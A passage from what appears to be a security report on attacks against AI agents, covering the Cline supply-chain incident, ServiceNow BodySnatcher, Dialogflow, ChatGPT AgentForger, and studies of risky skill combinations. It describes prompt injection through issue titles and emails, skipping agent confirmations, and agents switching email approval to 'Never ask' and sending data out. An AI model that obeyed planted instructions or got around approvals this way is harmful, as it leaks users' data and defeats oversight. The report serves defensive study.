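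Analysts disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith called OpenClaw an exceptionally valuable tool for an attacker, because it can run permanently in the background with access to the user's files and keys. Plate, who works for the rival vendor Endor Labs, noted that the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service, and compared the attack to a prank. Plate's assessment fits the evidence better, because Likhith described what OpenClaw can do once it is running, and Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data.

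The same script could have installed a program that steals passwords. With the other two tokens, the attacker could also have altered Cline's editor extension, which had more than 5 million installs and could update automatically. Cline had revoked those tokens by the time of the release, but anyone who stole them in late January would have had more than a week to use them.

Other attackers have shown less restraint. In November 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported a fake Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The extension collected information about the victim's computer and tried to open a connection that would let the attacker control the computer.

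### Did the thief use the route Khan found?

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) says nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief took the token, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the triage workflow. Many reports still treat Clinejection as the proven cause of the unauthorised release. The Hacker News first says it is unclear who was responsible, then describes Khan's route as "exactly what happened".

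Cline has confirmed that its triage workflow was vulnerable, that an attacker could have used the cache to reach the tokens, and that someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Its post-mortem describes the steps between the vulnerable workflow and the release as things an attacker "could" do. It does not identify a particular issue or nightly run through which the token was stolen.

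Khan showed on his own copy of the repository that a title could make Claude run an attacker's code, but he does not report stealing any tokens from Cline. His main evidence about the real repository is a series of nightly runs that failed between 31 January and 3 February. In those runs, the clean-up part of a standard workflow step stopped without producing any output. Cacheract hides its code in that part, and Khan says legitimate failures of this kind are extremely rare. In his original post, he thought someone had poisoned the cache but was not certain they had entered through the triage workflow. *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying after the release that someone found his test repository and used the method to attack Cline directly.

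Michael Bargury of Zenity used Raptor, an investigation tool built on Claude Code, to identify a likely culprit (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). He recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. A user called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", had opened it on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. The issue's title was an instruction for Claude to install a package from the user's fork. The user closed the issue about five minutes later and renamed it "user error".

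Khan's test repository had been public, and Bargury concludes that the user copied the method from it. Bargury thinks the user was probably a bug hunter rather than a criminal, because the same account had also probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for security testing. The payload in version 2.3.0 was harmless, which is consistent with this view but only weak evidence of good intentions.

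Bargury's certainty varies across his publications. His first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the issue the "confirmed" way in. His final report attributes both the theft and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence. But his working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), assign low confidence to the claim that this user published version 2.3.0, because there was "no direct evidence". The notes also raise the possibility that a third person obtained the stolen tokens. An early draft wrongly suggested that the account belonged to Khan, which is a good reason to check Raptor's other conclusions.

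The archive proves that someone attempted the attack on Cline's real repository. It does not show how Claude responded, and Bargury could not recover the program the package would have downloaded. Still, the attempt came three days before the nightly failures, and the thief later used a token that the nightly workflow held. A token stolen from a maintainer's laptop would explain the release but not the failures. Khan's route is by far the most likely explanation, but it is still unknown who published the release.

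### What would have interrupted the attack

Removing the issue title from Claude's prompt would have blocked Khan's version of the attack. Claude would still have had to read issues to triage them, so an attacker could have moved the instructions into the main text. A model that usually refused such instructions would have slowed the attacker down, but the attacker could easily have opened another issue and tried again.

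Khan recommended removing Claude's ability to run commands and change files. An attacker could still have influenced Claude's replies and perhaps used its web access to send out information, but could not have installed the package or reached the cache. Sorting issues doesn't require running commands, so Cline would have lost little. Cline now compares the original setup to giving every GitHub user access to its command line.

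If the nightly workflow had not used the cache, the attacker would have controlled a temporary computer and obtained Cline's key for Claude, but not the publishing tokens. Each build would have taken a few minutes longer, but the change would also have protected the tokens from any other compromised workflow, whether or not it used AI.

Separate identities and package names for nightly releases would have let the attacker publish harmful software only to people testing the nightly version, but would not have prevented the theft. Revoking the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release on 17 February, but not one before 9 February.

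Cline has since removed the AI triage workflow, stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and moved all npm releases to trusted publishing. The last two changes depend on each other. Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived token to steal, but npm accepts anything the approved workflow publishes. An attacker who could still poison that workflow's cache could probably publish a release during the nightly run, with genuine proof that it came from Cline.

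## Company agent platforms: a weak identity check that hands over an agent's powers

The npm registry accepted the unauthorised Cline release because its publisher had a valid token. ServiceNow, whose cloud platform large companies use to run IT support and other internal work, relied on an even weaker check in its chatbot until October 2025. Anyone who knew a password that was the same for every customer could enter an employee's email address, and the chatbot would treat them as that employee. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for online business software, found that an outsider could then have an AI agent create an administrator account for them. AppOmni published the attack in January 2026 under the name BodySnatcher.

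### One password for every customer

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a "topic", a fixed procedure such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. When a message arrives from Slack, ServiceNow checks a secret, which works like a password, to confirm that the message came from the company's Slack connection. It then matches the employee who wrote the message to a ServiceNow account, a step it calls auto-linking.

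ServiceNow later added connections of this kind to let outside AI agents talk to its own. It gave these connections the same secret at every customer, and the secret never changed. Auto-linking on them required only an email address.

To speak to the chatbot as an employee, an attacker needed both the secret, which got them past the connection's check, and that employee's email address, which made ServiceNow treat them as the employee. AppOmni doesn't explain how an outsider would learn the secret, but an administrator at any customer could presumably have found it in their company's copy of the software.

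Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities carries a related risk. A software supplier can use one blueprint to create agents for many customers. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), an attacker who controls the blueprint can add a login credential to it and sign in as any of its agents at any customer.

### Why multi-factor login did not help

Many companies require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when employees log in to ServiceNow. BodySnatcher let an attacker bypass the login page by sending messages through the chatbot's connection for outside services, where ServiceNow required no second proof.

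ServiceNow did offer a stricter option that requires one during account linking. Costello says this would have stopped the attack before the impersonation. He warns administrators that the setting works only if the script that links accounts also carries out the check.

Requiring everyone to log in through the company's central sign-on system would block the attacker's new account but might not stop the attack. Costello argues that an attacker could have told the agent to enable direct login, or to create a web address through which anyone could read and change records without an account. He doesn't report testing either method.

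### What the agent added

AppOmni considered the security risk "relatively minimal" when no agent was involved. An attacker could make the chatbot pass a message to a human in IT support that appeared to come from, say, an administrator, such as a request for a new contractor account. But ServiceNow sent all replies to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so the attacker could not answer questions or see whether the trick had worked. The risk might have been greater for a company that had built unusually powerful chatbot topics.

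Costello then found a topic for starting AI agents, which ServiceNow did not let customers open in the normal design tool. Any active agent would run if the user had the necessary permissions, although administrators generally believed that an agent could run only where their company had deployed it. ServiceNow's official entrance for outside agents required an account, but the chatbot's entrance led to the same topic without one.

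Costello needed an agent that every customer had, so that the same attack would work on any of them. ServiceNow supplied an example agent, the Record management AI agent, which had the same identifier everywhere and could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and the roles assigned to them as records, so an attacker who can add one of each can create an administrator.

Costello posed as an existing administrator and asked the agent to do both in a single request. The second record had to include the new account's identifier, which he could not see. The agent had just created the account, so it had the identifier and filled it in.

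The agent also asked for confirmation before each step. Costello couldn't read these questions, but he got past them by waiting eight to ten seconds and then sending a message telling the agent to proceed. LayerX had got past Claude's confirmations in much the same way. Costello then used the "Forgot Password?" link to set a password for the new account and logged in as an administrator. He does not say how many attempts this took.

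| | Identity flaw alone | Identity flaw with the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the attacker could pose as | Any user whose email address they knew | The same |
| What they could do as that user | Send messages to the chatbot or support staff | Give tasks to any active agent the user could run |
| Effect of not seeing replies | No way to hold a conversation | Little, because the agent kept track of the task |
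| Worst outcome AppOmni describes | A phishing message to IT support | Full control of the company's ServiceNow platform |

The agent had no authority that the administrator lacked. According to ServiceNow's description in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could perform whatever operations the impersonated user "is entitled to perform". Administrators could always create accounts, but someone impersonating one in the chatbot had no practical way to do so until an agent could act on a typed request. The damage from the identity flaw therefore depends on which agents a company has switched on. Costello told the news site TechInformed that even dormant agents become potential weapons when someone finds such a flaw, and he advises companies to delete unused ones.

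### An honest agent with the wrong user

BodySnatcher worked without prompt injection. The agent received Costello's request as the objective of a user whom the platform had already identified as an administrator. The agent was not a confused deputy, because it was serving only one user, whom ServiceNow had misidentified. Ignoring every instruction hidden in a document would not have stopped the model from creating the account. The model might have refused to give an outside email address full control, but administrators sometimes have good reasons to do that.

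AppOmni's separate research on ServiceNow did use prompt injection. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* explains that an employee with few permissions could hide instructions in a data field that a more senior colleague's agent would later read. That agent could then recruit more powerful agents. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. ServiceNow called the behaviour intentional and clarified its documentation. Better resistance to injection would help against this attack but not against BodySnatcher.

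### ServiceNow's fix

AppOmni reported BodySnatcher on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the Record management agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. ServiceNow published its advisory on 12 January 2026 and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

Replacing the secret would have stopped Costello's attack, but anyone who learned the new secret could have impersonated employees again. If ServiceNow had only removed the agent, an attacker could still have posed as any employee and looked for another useful agent, including any the targeted company had built. Using a custom agent would have required more knowledge of that company, because custom agents do not have the same identifier everywhere. Sending confirmation requests to the real administrator would have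 blocked the new account, but not tasks that other agents perform without asking.

AppOmni calls these fixes "point-in-time" because customers can recreate the same weaknesses in their own connections and agents. Its recommendations are sensible, but it sells a product for protecting ServiceNow agents. It also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, without comparing it with others.

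ServiceNow told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. How reassuring this is depends on which records it checked, because Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether someone impersonated the user. An investigator would need other clues, such as an administrator's request arriving from an unfamiliar internet address. *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that someone apparently used a different ServiceNow flaw to reach customer data.

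### Google Dialogflow: from one chatbot to the others

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) describes how someone with permission to edit one of these agents could take over others in the same Google Cloud project, the unit in which a customer groups its services.

The attacker needed permission to update one agent's playbooks, which set out how its conversations should go. This limits the realistic attackers to insiders and people who have taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). Playbooks can contain Code Blocks, which are short Python programs, so anyone who could edit a playbook could also run code.

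Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment. One file there handled each block before it ran, and any block could overwrite that file. Varonis replaced the file with a version that sent conversations to an outside server and could make a chatbot ask users to re-enter their passwords. The code posted these requests directly, as though the model had written them, so Varonis didn't need to trick the model.

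An attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the developer's console would look normal while the altered file kept running. Google's logs did not record the overwrite. The earlier playbook update did appear in the audit logs, so customers can search for it.

If Google had given each agent a separate environment, the attacker would have controlled only the agent they could already edit. Blocking the environment's internet access would have made it harder to collect conversations, but the chatbots could still have shown users a link to a fake login page. Varonis found that this internet access also bypassed VPC Service Controls, which Google's customers use to keep data from leaving protected services.

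Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished in June, but neither company has described what changed. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that customers do not need to take any action, but Varonis says both companies recommend reviewing past playbook updates. Neither company knows of a real attack using the flaw. Varonis tested it only in its own Google Cloud environment.

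According to NIST's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail*, Google patched another Dialogflow flaw in March 2026. The flaw let a user with certain roles import a malicious playbook and possibly take over the whole project. Companies would be wise to limit playbook permissions as strictly as permission to run programs.

### ChatGPT: a link that builds an agent

OpenAI's Workspace Agents can work in services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. An employee creates one by describing it to a builder in ChatGPT. In July 2026, Zenity Labs reported that a link could supply this description, and that the builder began work as soon as the page opened, without waiting for the employee to press "send".

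Zenity named the attack AgentForger and classified it as cross-site request forgery, in which a link or web page makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. The attacker did not need an account at the company. The victim had to click the link while signed in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents, and have already connected at least one service.

In Zenity's test, the builder created an agent and attached the services the victim had connected earlier, so no new permission screen appeared. Sending mail through Outlook normally required approval, but the prompt in the link instructed the builder to change that setting to "Never ask". The builder then published the agent, scheduled it to run every five minutes, and started a preview, which was a real run with access to the victim's accounts.

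From then on, the attacker could email tasks to the victim's mailbox, and the agent would carry them out and email back the results. The agent's standing instructions included obeying these emails, so the attacker did not have to trick the model with them.

Zenity Labs used the agent to map the organisation's staff and projects, collect pay data and a confidential board presentation, and find a password in Slack. It also used the victim's account to send colleagues a Teams message with a link to a fake login page.

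SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls the forged agent invisible, which is probably too strong. The builder worked on a page in the victim's own browser, and the prompt Zenity published contains no instruction to hide the agent. An employee who glanced at the page might have noticed, but one who closed it after the agent went live would not have been asked to approve anything and would have had no reason to look again.

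Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the prompt, and there is no evidence that anyone had abused it. The fix stops links from giving the builder instructions. If OpenAI had instead stopped the builder from changing approval settings, a link could still have created an agent that read the victim's mail, but the agent would have needed the victim's approval to send anything back. This second change would also limit the damage if an attacker found another way to give the builder instructions, but neither Zenity nor TechRadar reports that OpenAI made it.

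## Agent skills that are safe alone and unsafe together

The agent that Zenity's link created in ChatGPT was dangerous because the victim had connected services that could read private data and services that could send it. A user can create the same combination by installing skills, even if the product has no flaw. Suppose one skill only reads files on the computer and another only exchanges data with websites. A reviewer checking each skill separately would find that the file reader can't send anything out and that the network skill has nothing private to send. But an assistant with both can read a contract and upload it.

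### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this observation into a theorem. A capability is anything a system can do. A capability hypergraph consists of a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule is a pair (S, T), which means that a system with every capability in S can also reach those in T. The example needs the capabilities *read*, *send* and *leak*, and one rule:

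({read, send}, {leak})

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything a system starting with A can reach. We compute it by starting with A, applying every rule whose requirements are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. We treat *leak* as forbidden and call a set safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

| Installed skills | A | cl(A) | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
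| File reader | {read} | {read} | Yes |
| Network skill | {send} | {send} | Yes |
| Both | {read, send} | {read, send, leak} | No |

Two safe sets have produced an unsafe one, and a single example is enough to prove that safety is not preserved under union.

Safe sets can become unsafe together because a rule can require more than one capability. If every rule required only one, anything reachable from two sets together would be reachable from one of them alone. Then cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and safe sets would always combine safely.

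Removing capabilities from a safe set cannot make it unsafe, because an agent can't do more with fewer capabilities. The set {read, send} is a minimal unsafe set because removing either capability makes it safe. The composites in the CWE catalogue have the same property. Attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal, show this property by joining steps with "and".

Spera says this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians already knew it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. His contribution is to apply it to AI agents, where reviewers often approve each component separately.

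He goes too far in concluding that checks on single components can never guarantee the safety of the whole. If a company refused every skill that uses the network, no combination of the remaining skills could leak data by the rule above, though the company would lose all its network skills, including the harmless ones. The theorem rules out the more convenient policy of accepting every skill that is safe by itself and assuming that the collection is safe too.

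Spera also examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks to see how often "and" rules occur in practice. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together, as booking a flight might require both a price and a visa check. This shows that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure unsafe behaviour. An automatic rule identified many of the dependencies, and Spera had not yet finished repeating the count on two further datasets.

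### How many pairs could be dangerous

The theorem does not establish how many real skills form such pairs. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to count them with a method called SkillReact. They attempted to download 5,128 entries from ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, and obtained 1,520. Their scanner searched each skill's code and documentation for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over the network, using credentials and starting programs. They then listed ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of capabilities. One pattern, data exfiltration, combines reading files with sending data over the network.

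The scanner found a forbidden pattern in 869 individual skills. The other 651 were safe alone in this narrow sense, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%), the two skills together matched at least one forbidden pattern.

Data exfiltration appears in 72% of the flagged pairs. None of the 651 skills can both read files and access the network, so the number of these pairs is the number of skills that read files multiplied by the number that access the network. This count depends only on how common each ability is, and would be the same even if no agent had ever used both.

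The scanner also made many mistakes, because it reacted to words as well as code. A phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill handles credentials. On a sample of 50 skills, the scanner's labels for file reading agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6's barely more often than by chance.

To estimate how many matches were real risks, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 of them, 20 for each pattern. Each match linked one pair of skills to one pattern, and a pair could match several patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged every sampled match, and then a person who could see both verdicts made the final decision. After weighting for how common each pattern is, they estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Only 2 of the 20 data exfiltration matches were real.

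The weighted rate implies about 14,400 real matches among the 651 skills. It also implies that about 4% of all pairs are risky, but only if a pair's matches are all real or all false, which Wang and colleagues did not test. They also warn that their one human judge may have leaned towards the models' opinions.

The 22.25% and 18.2% figures describe pairs of skills in a registry, not how often those pairs are exploited, and nobody counted how many users have installed both skills in a pair. A risk is "real" here if both skills have the capabilities in question and could plausibly cause harm in an agent that lets all its skills work together freely. Someone would still have to start the attack, and the model would have to carry it out.

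Even a low rate of risky pairs could matter to someone with many skills, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of skills. If 4% of pairs were risky, a random selection of 15 skills from the 651 would contain about four risky pairs out of 105. People choose skills to suit their work, so the actual number could be higher or lower.

### From possible pairs to working chains

Two skills are harmless together if the agent has no way to pass data between them. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into a search program called KnotScryer. The program connects two skills only if their files contain evidence that the agent can see one skill's output and supply it to the other in a form the other accepts. It then searches for chains of connected skills that could carry private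 data or strangers' text to a forbidden operation, such as running code. Finally, a language model judges whether a single plausible task could lead an agent through the whole chain.

KnotScryer found 612 chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. It found only 13 among 1,062 popular skills, so nearly all the chains probably include a skill that few people use.

Risky combinations appear far rarer here than SkillReact's estimate implies. The 13,598 skills form about 92 million pairs, and 612 is a tiny fraction of that, whereas Wang and colleagues projected more than 8,000 risky pairs among 651 skills. But KnotScryer requires more evidence and limits its search, and its developers say they cannot measure how many chains it misses, so the true prevalence is very uncertain.

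The researchers also tried to exploit all 612 chains, using three agent programs with three models each. They planted instructions in outside content that the chain's first skill would read, then gave the agent a general task that called only for that skill. Each combination of agent and model had up to two tries, and an attack succeeded if the agent then used the last skill in the chain. On average, 79.2% of the attacks succeeded, but KnotScryer had already selected these chains as exploitable. When the researchers chose chains by looser matching and tested them with the model GLM-5.1, fewer than one in five attempts worked, compared with 85.6% for KnotScryer's selection.

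One test closely resembles the attack on the bookkeeper's inbox. An agent had one skill for reading Outlook email and another for sending email to anyone. The inbox held a message about audit contracts and a separate phishing email. The phishing email asked the agent to send the audit information to the attacker and named the sending skill. When the user asked the agent to check the mail and handle what was needed, it sent the contract amounts and supplier names to the attacker. The agent refused to send anything when the researchers repeated the test without the sending skill.

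### What models did with the skills

Spera's theorem, SkillReact's pair counts and KnotScryer's search describe what is possible. KnotScryer's attack tests and three other sets of experiments measure what models did.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCR-Bench, which compares agents with one skill to agents with two. In its main test, one skill finds something, such as a device or a file, and the other can change it. Nine models tried 150 such pairs five times each in a simulated environment. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on the target the first had found.

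No trials were harmful when the agent had only the finding skill, and 1.4% were when it had only the acting skill. When the agent had both skills and an ordinary request that did not tell it to chain them, an average of 33.6% of trials were harmful. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counts a trial as harmful only if it includes both a discovery and an action, and one skill can rarely provide both.

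The differences between models are more informative, since all of them had the same pairs of skills.

| Model | Harmful trials with both skills |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% |

A newer model was not always safer, as the two GPT models show.

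SCR-Bench also tested whether agents would install a harmful skill after a security-review skill endorsed it. Five models installed it in an average of 1.1% of trials without a review and 83.9% with the endorsement. Claude Opus 4.5, which had completed none of the harmful pairs in the main test, installed it in all 401 trials. This is good evidence that agents trust one another's components too easily, but it isn't a case of two safe skills becoming unsafe together, because one was harmful by itself.

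Xie and colleagues also report that risky approvals on the benchmark rose from 15.7% to 27.0%, a relative increase of 71.8%, when agents saw related material. This material was an ordinary description of the task and did not come from another skill. In a smaller set of 52 cases, plain findings from another skill raised approvals only from 14.6% to 18.4%, while more strongly worded advice raised them to 39.6%.

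*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains in realistic office work. Its 380 tasks cover 76 job roles, and each has a clean version and two versions with prompt injection, for 1,140 records in all. One injection names the skills to use, and the other describes only the business steps, as an attacker would if they didn't know which skills the victim had installed. The skills were among the 1,000 most downloaded on ClawHub and had passed ClawHub's checks.

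Liu and colleagues distinguish between forming a chain and completing the attack. A chain forms when the agent passes the same sensitive data through every skill in it, and the attack succeeds only if the last skill then does the harm. When the injections named no skills, DeepSeek-V4 on the agent program Nanobot formed chains in 64.1% of tasks and completed the attack in 45.6%. For GPT-5.4 on the same program, the figures were 25.8% and 15.2%.

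In a test with DeepSeek-V4, chains of three skills succeeded most often, averaging 55.4%, compared with 35.2% for two skills and 21.8% for six. The researchers think a middle skill makes the final step look routine. In their example, one skill reads passwords from a configuration file, another formats them as an audit report, and a third emails the report to an outside "audit team". They think each skill beyond the third adds another chance for the agent to fail or lose track. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

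The earliest of these experiments concerned tools. *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), by Li, He and colleagues (2025), studied an attacker who gives an agent a series of innocent-looking requests, perhaps from a stolen account. In one example, the attacker asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to free up space by deleting all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

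The researchers built 483 such chains, each with two to six tool calls. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 carried out the final step within three tries in 91.2% of cases on average. However, the researchers had already written the earlier steps into the conversation, so the test measured only whether the models would take the last one.

*STAC* also tested a prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of the whole conversation before each tool call. The prompt cut the attack's success rate on the first try from 87.4% to 58.6%, but an attacker who could rephrase the request brought it back to 86.7% by the third try.

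### An open request needs no special skills

SkillReact's own tests of model behaviour produced a result that seems to contradict the others. Wang and colleagues chose pairs of skills that together could download a program and run it, then asked models directly to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued attack commands in all 39 trials, although in three it only downloaded the program. In a later test with cleaner settings, Haiku carried out the whole attack in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the program eight times but never ran it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

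To test whether the skills mattered, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only which skills were installed. They used six models from other developers, with three runs each.

| Skills installed | Runs in which the model complied |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One half of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other half | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

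Compliance was highest with no skills, and the risky pair had no more effect than an unrelated pair. The models again differed sharply on the same request. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 complied in all nine of their trials with risky pairs, while Qwen3.7-max complied fully in one.

This is strong evidence that a model willing to obey an openly harmful request will agree to it without a risky pair of skills. It is weaker evidence about whether such a pair makes harm possible. The six models had no tools and only wrote replies, so they could agree without any capability that a skill might have supplied. The Claude models had tools, but one was a command line, which can download and run a program by itself. The samples are also small, and Wang and colleagues did not run the same comparison on Haiku.

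### What the combination adds and what the model decides

The experiments differ in how the attack begins and in what they use for comparison, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | How the attack begins | Without the combination | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillReact's control | The user asks openly for harm | 94% comply | 61% comply |
| SCR-Bench's main test | The user makes an ordinary request | 0% to 1.4% | 33.6% |
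| KnotScryer | An outsider plants instructions | Refusal, in the one case tested | 79.2% |
| CompoSkill | An outsider plants instructions | Not tested | 12.1% to 45.8%, depending on model and agent program |
| STAC | An attacker poses as the user | 72.8% | 95.1% |

The most obvious thing a combination adds is capability. Xie and colleagues write the risk of a chain as

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent follows the chain and q is the probability that harm results if it does. Removing a skill that the chain cannot work without makes q zero, however willing the model is. A more cautious model lowers a. If a is 50% and q is 60%, for instance, the risk is 30%, and a model that follows the chain only one time in ten brings it down to 6%.

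How much capability a pair of skills adds depends on what the agent can already do. An agent with a command line or one broad skill gains little from another way to read files or send data. Broad skills seem to be common, since SkillReact's scanner found a forbidden pattern inside 57% of single ClawHub skills, although it overcounted. Pairs matter most for agents whose owners have deliberately given them only narrow tools.

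A combination can also disguise the harm. In SkillReact's cleaner test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every open request to download and run a program, but it complied with 75.1% of KnotScryer's attacks, where the instructions came in content a skill had fetched. The two tests used different tasks and agent software, so the comparison is rough. In STAC's tighter comparison, 72.8% of attacks succeeded with the final request alone, and adding an innocent-looking history raised that to 95.1%.

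CompoSkill's results can't separate the effect of the skills from that of the injected instructions, because Liu and colleagues never removed a skill to see what happened. STAC offers a partial check on real tools. With GPT-4.1 and MCP servers for files and web browsing, attackers who prepared a chain succeeded 35.5% of the time, and those who improvised succeeded 12.5% of the time. These rates are much lower than in the simulated environments, where the attacker knew in advance what data the agent could reach.

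The choice of model makes the largest measured difference. In SCR-Bench, the share of harmful trials ranged from 0% to 91.5% across models given the same skills. But a model that scores well on one benchmark may not be safe in an agent with different skills or software. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result on SCR-Bench's pairs and one of the two worst on its endorsements. In KnotScryer's tests, GPT-5.5 went along with 96.9% of attacks in the agent program OpenCode and 51.1% in OpenClaw, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with 68.0% in OpenCode and 92.3% in OpenClaw.

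The evidence supports limiting which skills an agent can combine, even when the model is good, because an agent can't use a skill it lacks, however an attack is worded. This works only if none of the agent's other tools can do the same job. Removing the sending skill stopped KnotScryer's email attack, but an agent that could also open web addresses might have found another way to get the data out.

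### What scanning one skill at a time can catch

Registries and security companies mostly scan skills individually. Their scanners look for malicious code, hidden instructions and excessive permissions, so they find nothing in a skill that does one useful thing and does it as described. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes how an attacker can also make small changes to several skills so that they work together while each one still passes inspection.

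Scanning is nevertheless more useful against combinations than some of these researchers suggest. KnotScryer's developers compared their 612 chains with the results of a scanner from Cisco. The scanner had rated every skill safe in only 84 chains (13.7%). It had flagged at least one skill in 522, and the remaining six lacked complete results. The scanner could not have identified the chains themselves, but a user who removed every flagged skill would have broken those 522 anyway. That user would also have lost any useful skills that the scanner had flagged wrongly.

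Liu and colleagues tested this kind of strict removal with three scanners. Without a scanner, agents formed harmful chains in 63.2% of tasks. Removing the flagged skills lowered the rate to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on the scanner. Liu and colleagues emphasise that at least half of the chains survived, but the scanners prevented between a third and a half of them without ever examining combinations of skills. The agents' scores on ordinary work changed little with two of the scanners and fell from 0.69 to 0.60 with the strictest.

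Checking all installed skills together would address this gap. Wang and colleagues propose a checker that adds a new skill's capabilities to those already installed and warns the user if the combination matches a forbidden pattern. The check takes less than a millisecond, but its accuracy is a problem because it relies on the same labels as their study, where about four in five matches were false alarms. Users who see that many false warnings will soon ignore them, as they do with approval prompts.

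Checking pairs is not always enough either. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) give an example with three tools, each of which may run in two of a company's three network zones. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone permits all three. They therefore propose policies that cover every tool in a session and tighten as the agent handles more sensitive data.

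## What the cases share, where they differ and who is responsible

A user who installs two skills that are dangerous together has created the combination, and may be the only person who knows both are installed. In most of the attacks on products, the vendor created the combination by letting one feature rely on another.

The table compares thirteen cases. "Final access" means what the researchers or criminals achieved and excludes what might have followed. The prompt injection column has "No" where the attacker sent a whole request in the user's name, because the software misidentified the sender before the model read anything. Some researchers would call that direct prompt injection.

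| Case | Starting access | Layers crossed | Prompt injection needed? | What the victim did | Final access | Real use | Who could fix it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Desktop preferences | The owner's inbox | All four | Yes, direct | Used Claude, and in one version installed a tool | Commands on the computer | None reported | Anthropic; employers in part |
| ShadowPrompt | A website | Identity, tools | No | Visited a page | Mail, files and contacts | None reported | Anthropic or Arkose Labs |
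| ClaudeBleed | A browser extension | Identity, tools, interface | No | Had the extension installed | Mail, files and private code | None reported | Anthropic |
| Claude Dispatch | A browser extension | Identity, tools, interface | No | Had the extension installed and Dispatch on | Commands on the computer | None known | Anthropic |
| EchoLeak | An employee's email address | Tools, interface | Yes, indirect | Asked Copilot a question | Company data | None, according to Microsoft | Microsoft |
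| CoSnitch | A link or web page | Configuration, tools | Only to plant a memory | Clicked the link, or asked for a summary | Connected email; lasting memories | None recorded | Microsoft |
| GitHub Copilot settings | Text in a project | Configuration, tools, interface | Yes, indirect | Asked about a file | Commands on the computer | None known | Microsoft |
| Cline release | A GitHub account | Identity, configuration, tools | Yes, on the likeliest route | Installed Cline | Software on users' computers | Yes | Cline |
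| Mini Shai-Hulud | An infected package | Configuration, tools | Only for rules files | Installed a package or opened a project | Passwords, keys and projects | Yes | Makers of editors and assistants; package registries |
| BodySnatcher | A shared secret and an email address | Identity, tools, interface | No | Nothing | An administrator account | None found | ServiceNow |
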